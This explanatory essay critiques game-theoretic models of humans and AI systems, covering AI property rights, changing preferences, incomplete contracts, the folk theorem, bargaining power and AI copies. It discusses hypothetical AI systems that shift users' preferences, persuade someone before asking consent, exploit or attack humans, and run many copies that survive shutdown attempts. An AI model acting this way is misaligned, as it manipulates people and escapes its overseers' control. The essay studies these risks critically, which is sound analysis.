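The remedy, trade between humans and AIs, is less secure. Suppose a lifetime of peaceful trade with an AI is worth 6000 to humanity, but only 600 of that would go to the AI's former owner. If the owner could gain 1000 by wiping the system and running a more obedient one, the owner would do so, although humanity as a whole would lose. Trade can keep the peace only if courts first restrain the owner, so the AI's right to sue matters more than it appears to in the two-player model.

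### Preferences that never change

Most of the models give each person a payoff that stays the same throughout. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from more basic reasons and values, often differently in different settings. Their preferences also depend on other people, as when a parent cares about a child's well-being. Preferences can change through learning, reflection or deliberate effort, such as practising an art form to appreciate it better.

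Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept the use of payoffs in some settings. When people buy groceries, plan a trip or do maths homework, they usually know how to weigh quality against cost or time against comfort, so a single number can represent what they want. Problems arise when a modeller uses that number to represent what a person wants across their whole life. For example, a person's rating of how well a chatbot followed her instructions doesn't show how much she thinks it should shape her career.

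One proposal for general assistants would replace the person's preferences with the standards of a role, such as that of a good assistant. Everyone affected would negotiate these standards. They would give the system guidance when a person's preferences conflict or change, but they would also move some of the difficulty to the negotiation, where participants will disagree and have reasons to bargain strategically.

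Preferences are hardest to model when the AI system itself can change them. In an example from Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each further one at +100. If the system adds up his reactions as they occur, n conspiracy theories are worth

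−100 + 100(n − 1) = 100(n − 2).

Showing more than two of them is better than doing nothing, which is worth 0. Showing ten is worth 800 if judged by Bob's reactions at the time, but −1,000 if judged by the preferences he started with.

Holding the system to his initial preferences would protect this Bob. But if he had started as a believer, the system would have kept him one, even though he would have returned to his ordinary views if left alone. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals for the system. Each either encourages influence that people may not want or is so cautious that the system may often do nothing.

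The same payoffs can also describe influence that seems welcome. For example, a music teacher might make a reluctant pupil practise until the pupil loves the piano. The payoffs don't determine which kind of influence is legitimate, so the modeller has to make that judgement and should say so.

Suppose a person values a plan at −20 and would refuse it today, but would value it at +5 after a week of persuasion. A system that counts only her later payoff will persuade her first and then ask. It still waits for her decision, as it should under the off-switch theorem, but her power to refuse no longer protects her from the plan.

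Experiments have begun to measure such effects. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 US adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some participants first discussed one of the three dilemmas with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while a control group read fixed AI-written points. Although the researchers had told the chatbots not to recommend a decision or advocate any values, participants who chatted put more weight on personal interests relative to social ones, by about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. The difference had nearly disappeared by the next dilemma, which participants faced without AI. Because the control group also read AI-written text, the study measures the effect of conversation, not of AI advice as a whole.

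In two of the experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), participants said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then talked for five minutes with one or the other, assigned at random. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. About two thirds of participants had preferred the AI at the start, so most of this gap seems to come from people becoming more willing to choose a human after talking to one.

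A 28-day study with 981 people gives clearer evidence of a shift towards AI. Daily conversations with ChatGPT moved people's preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. Some of the change may be learning, since people in the short experiments found the AI more supportive than they had expected. A modeller can represent such learning by changing people's beliefs while keeping their payoffs fixed.

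Assuming fixed preferences is reasonable in a model of a short period. The shift that Rahman and colleagues measured would hardly matter in a model of one purchase. Over years, though, even an unintended change in preferences can overturn a result. In Salib and Goldstein's game with a ban on deleting AIs, humans exploit the AIs and the AIs obey. If humans left the AIs alone, the AIs would do better to attack, so humans who grew kinder to AIs would be less safe. With the article's numbers, this happens once people value a unit of payoff to the AIs at more than a third of a unit to themselves.

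### A fixed list of moves and rules

A payoff table has to list everything the players can do, but real agreements always leave something out. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares giving an AI system a goal to writing a contract. A robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward does not cover vases. A human worker whose contract also mentioned only boxes would walk around the vase.

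There may be a good reason for the gap in the contract. Suppose 1,000 different things could go wrong, each with a probability of 0.1% and damage of 50. The average total loss is 50, but if each clause costs 1 to write, a complete contract costs 1,000, so it is sensible to leave the clauses out. A general rule that careless workers pay for what they break covers all 1,000 cases. Courts supply such implied terms, and others come from custom. The worker also knows that if she breaks the vase, she could lose her job or her reputation, or feel guilty.

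Programming a fixed set of norms into the robot would not solve the problem, because the right answer varies with the situation. The vase may not matter if the boxes hold urgently needed medical equipment, but it may matter a great deal if the patients consider it sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems that can work out what a community's norms imply in a new case.

In Salib and Goldstein's model of trade, each side either keeps a bargain or breaks it, but many real disputes are about what counts as keeping it. An AI might deliver a promised vaccine that has a side effect nobody had thought to mention, and a court would have to decide whether that was a breach. Property rights would give the AI something to lose, which supports the proposal to grant them. But the court would also have to decide what people can reasonably expect of an AI, and guilt or embarrassment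 might not restrain the AI between lawsuits.

Leaving a task out of a model can also reverse the conclusion drawn from it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a result by Holmström and Milgrom about teachers. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they may neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary can work better. Similarly, the makers of a self-driving car can easily reward the car for a quick journey, but it is harder to reward it for making room for other drivers. A stronger reward for speed may then make traffic worse, even though it would improve the results in a model that counts only delays and collisions.

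Salib and Goldstein reply that modellers normally take the moves from existing technology and institutions, and that law changes slowly. This is reasonable for a conflict that lasts days or weeks, but weaker for claims about decades, because people can rewrite the law in that time. They accept this when they reject a ban on deletion because humans might later repeal it. The same test should apply to the rights they favour, though they argue that trade would give humans a reason to keep those.

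### When almost any outcome is an equilibrium

Repeating a game makes cooperation possible, but it makes many other outcomes possible too. The folk theorem, which circulated among game theorists before anyone published it, describes how many. Take any average payoffs that the game can produce and that give each player more than the others could hold that player down to. If the game has no known end and the players care enough about the future, some equilibrium yields those payoffs. (With more than two players, the usual version needs a further technical condition.)

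The prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 shows how different these equilibria can be.

| Pattern of play | Person's average | AI system's average |
|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Both cooperate in odd rounds, and only the person does in even rounds | 1.5 | 4 |
| Both cooperate in odd rounds, and only the AI does in even rounds | 4 | 1.5 |
| Both always defect | 1 | 1 |

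All four patterns are equilibria if each player weights the next round at least 85% as much as the current one and if any departure leads to permanent defection. In the second row, the AI takes advantage of the person every other round. She accepts this because refusing would leave her with 1 a round instead of 1.5.

Rasmusen (1992) proves in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games* that, under similar conditions, any behaviour over any finite number of rounds is part of some equilibrium. This makes prediction even harder. Suppose the players have a record of 100 rounds to follow. If everyone follows the record to the end, they move to a good equilibrium, but if anyone departs from it, they switch at once to a bad one. Patient players will follow the record, whatever it contains. Rational play in the same game could therefore produce either a century of peace between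 people and AI systems or a century of exploitation.

Rasmusen concludes that a modeller must not only find a good equilibrium but also explain why the players would reach it. The blog post *Economic game theory's "folk theorem" is not empirically relevant* argues that no real-world outcome could prove the folk theorem wrong, since a game theorist can fit it to anything that happens. The theorem does rule out some outcomes, such as a player forever accepting less than it could secure alone, but this only weakly constrains a forecast.

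One way to choose between equilibria is to look at the strategies a population starts with. In a review of Robert Axelrod's book *The Complexity of Cooperation*, the game theorist Ken Binmore reassesses the computer tournaments that made tit-for-tat famous. When another researcher reran Axelrod's simulated evolution of the 63 entries, tit-for-tat made up little more than a sixth of the final population. Across all possible starting mixtures, it was the most common survivor only about a quarter of the time. When the simulation started with a different set of simple strategies, one that never forgives a defection usually won. A claim that reciprocating machines will spread cooperation therefore needs evidence about the strategies already in use.

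Social norms can also determine which equilibrium people reach. In the ultimatum game, any split of the money can be an equilibrium, yet proposers commonly keep only a little more than half. They have good reason to, because an offer below a third has roughly an even chance of being rejected. Binmore treats the rule a society uses to settle on a split as a social norm. In a study by Dvorak and colleagues, participants offered ChatGPT almost as much as they offered people, so this norm seems to apply to machines too, at least when a person receives the money.

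*Behavioral ethics meets natural justice* (2006) questions whether the folk theorem can explain human morality. It argues that the theorem's equilibria are not stable when several players keep adjusting their strategies, and that evolution has given people emotions that favour helping others. If so, a history of human cooperation is poor evidence of how AI systems without those emotions will behave, even if the payoffs are the same.

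Salib and Goldstein explain how players could choose between equilibria, which is the kind of explanation Rasmusen asks for. They argue that even if law does not constrain the players, it still serves as a Schelling point, an outcome that people settle on because each expects the others to. This works only if the AIs also expect humans to follow the law, and a record of broken promises would undermine that expectation.

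### Who sets the rules, and what counts as one AI system

A symmetric payoff table gives both sides equal bargaining positions, but in real negotiations much depends on what each side gets if they fail to agree. Suppose a company and its users are dividing 100 in value from a chatbot. Without a deal, the company would get 60 from other customers and the users would get 10 from a worse product. If each side receives that amount and they share the remaining 30 equally, the company ends up with 75 and the users with 25. If a rival product worth 30 to the users appears, the split becomes 65 to 35, although the chatbot has not changed.

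Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note a similar bias in perfect markets, which serve people's values in proportion to what each person owned at the start, so someone with little to trade has little influence on the result. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that everyone affected negotiate the standards for AI systems, but this will not remove the advantage of people who start with more unless the negotiation limits it.

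The right to decide can also differ from the power to decide, a distinction Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole. A person may have the right to stop an AI system but lack the information to know when she should. In Aghion and Tirole's model, giving the person in charge more information has a drawback, because an agent who expects to be overruled has less reason to investigate. The person in charge can therefore sometimes gain by staying uninformed. It would be dangerous to apply that result where the main purpose of oversight is to catch rare disasters.

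Models of a user and an AI system often leave out the company that chose the system's goal. In experiments by Chasnov and colleagues, a machine reached its own best outcome because its designers had let it choose the rule people responded to. If a society adopted such machines, a payoff table with only users and machines would show who gains from the rule but not who could change it.

The number of AI players is just as hard to settle. Salib and Goldstein say they do not resolve how to tell one AI system from another. They suggest that the first AGI might draw investment away from rivals, and they argue that coordinated copies act as one player. But copies do not always share a goal. If one copy of a chatbot bargains for a buyer and another for the seller, they are opponents. A thousand copies that answer customers under the same shop's instructions are closer to one player.

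Copying also changes how much power each side has. Suppose an AI has 1,000 copies and a company's attempt to shut down any one of them works 99.9% of the time. If failures are independent, the chance of stopping them all is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Punishment may also be a weaker deterrent, because when one copy is deleted, the others can continue its work. A repeated game that models "the AI" as one lasting player leaves out these effects, as well as updates that replace the player between rounds.

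### What a simple model is good for

Salib and Goldstein defend their model as a simplification that isolates the most important features of a complex system. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defend the off-switch game similarly, comparing it to the prisoner's dilemma as a simple model of many more complicated situations. A simple model also makes its assumptions easy to see. Anyone can split the human player into several or change a payoff and recalculate, which is much harder with an essay that only predicts conflict.

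This defence works when the claim is about a mechanism that the missing details do not interfere with. If a car always yields, pedestrians who learn this have less reason to wait. That holds for any number of pedestrians, and almost regardless of how much a delay matters. The off-switch game shows that uncertainty about what a person wants can give a system a reason to ask her. It cannot show how often a real system should ask, because that depends on the person's errors, what each side knows and whether the system can change her mind.

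A small model is most persuasive as a counterexample. One plausible set of payoffs that still leads to conflict is enough to refute the claim that a ban on deleting AIs would always prevent conflict. But a modeller who wants to recommend a law has to show that the result holds across the payoffs that might be true.

### A checklist for readers

1. **Players:** Find out who makes each decision and who bears the cost. If these are different people, split the player and work out the result again.
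2. **Preferences:** Ask whether the AI system can change what people want. If it can, check whether the author judges the outcome by their earlier or later preferences.
3. **Moves:** Add a milder option, and a way for the players to change the rules.
4. **Payoffs:** Change the numbers while keeping them plausible. Be wary of a policy that works only in a narrow range.
5. **Equilibria:** Count them. If there are several, look for a law, a norm or a history that would lead people to the one the author favours.
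6. **Power:** Ask who wrote the rules and what each side gets if it walks away.
7. **Boundaries:** Check whether copying, updating or deleting the AI system would change the number of players.
8. **Evidence:** Name an observation that would count against the claim. If there is none, do not use the model as a forecast.
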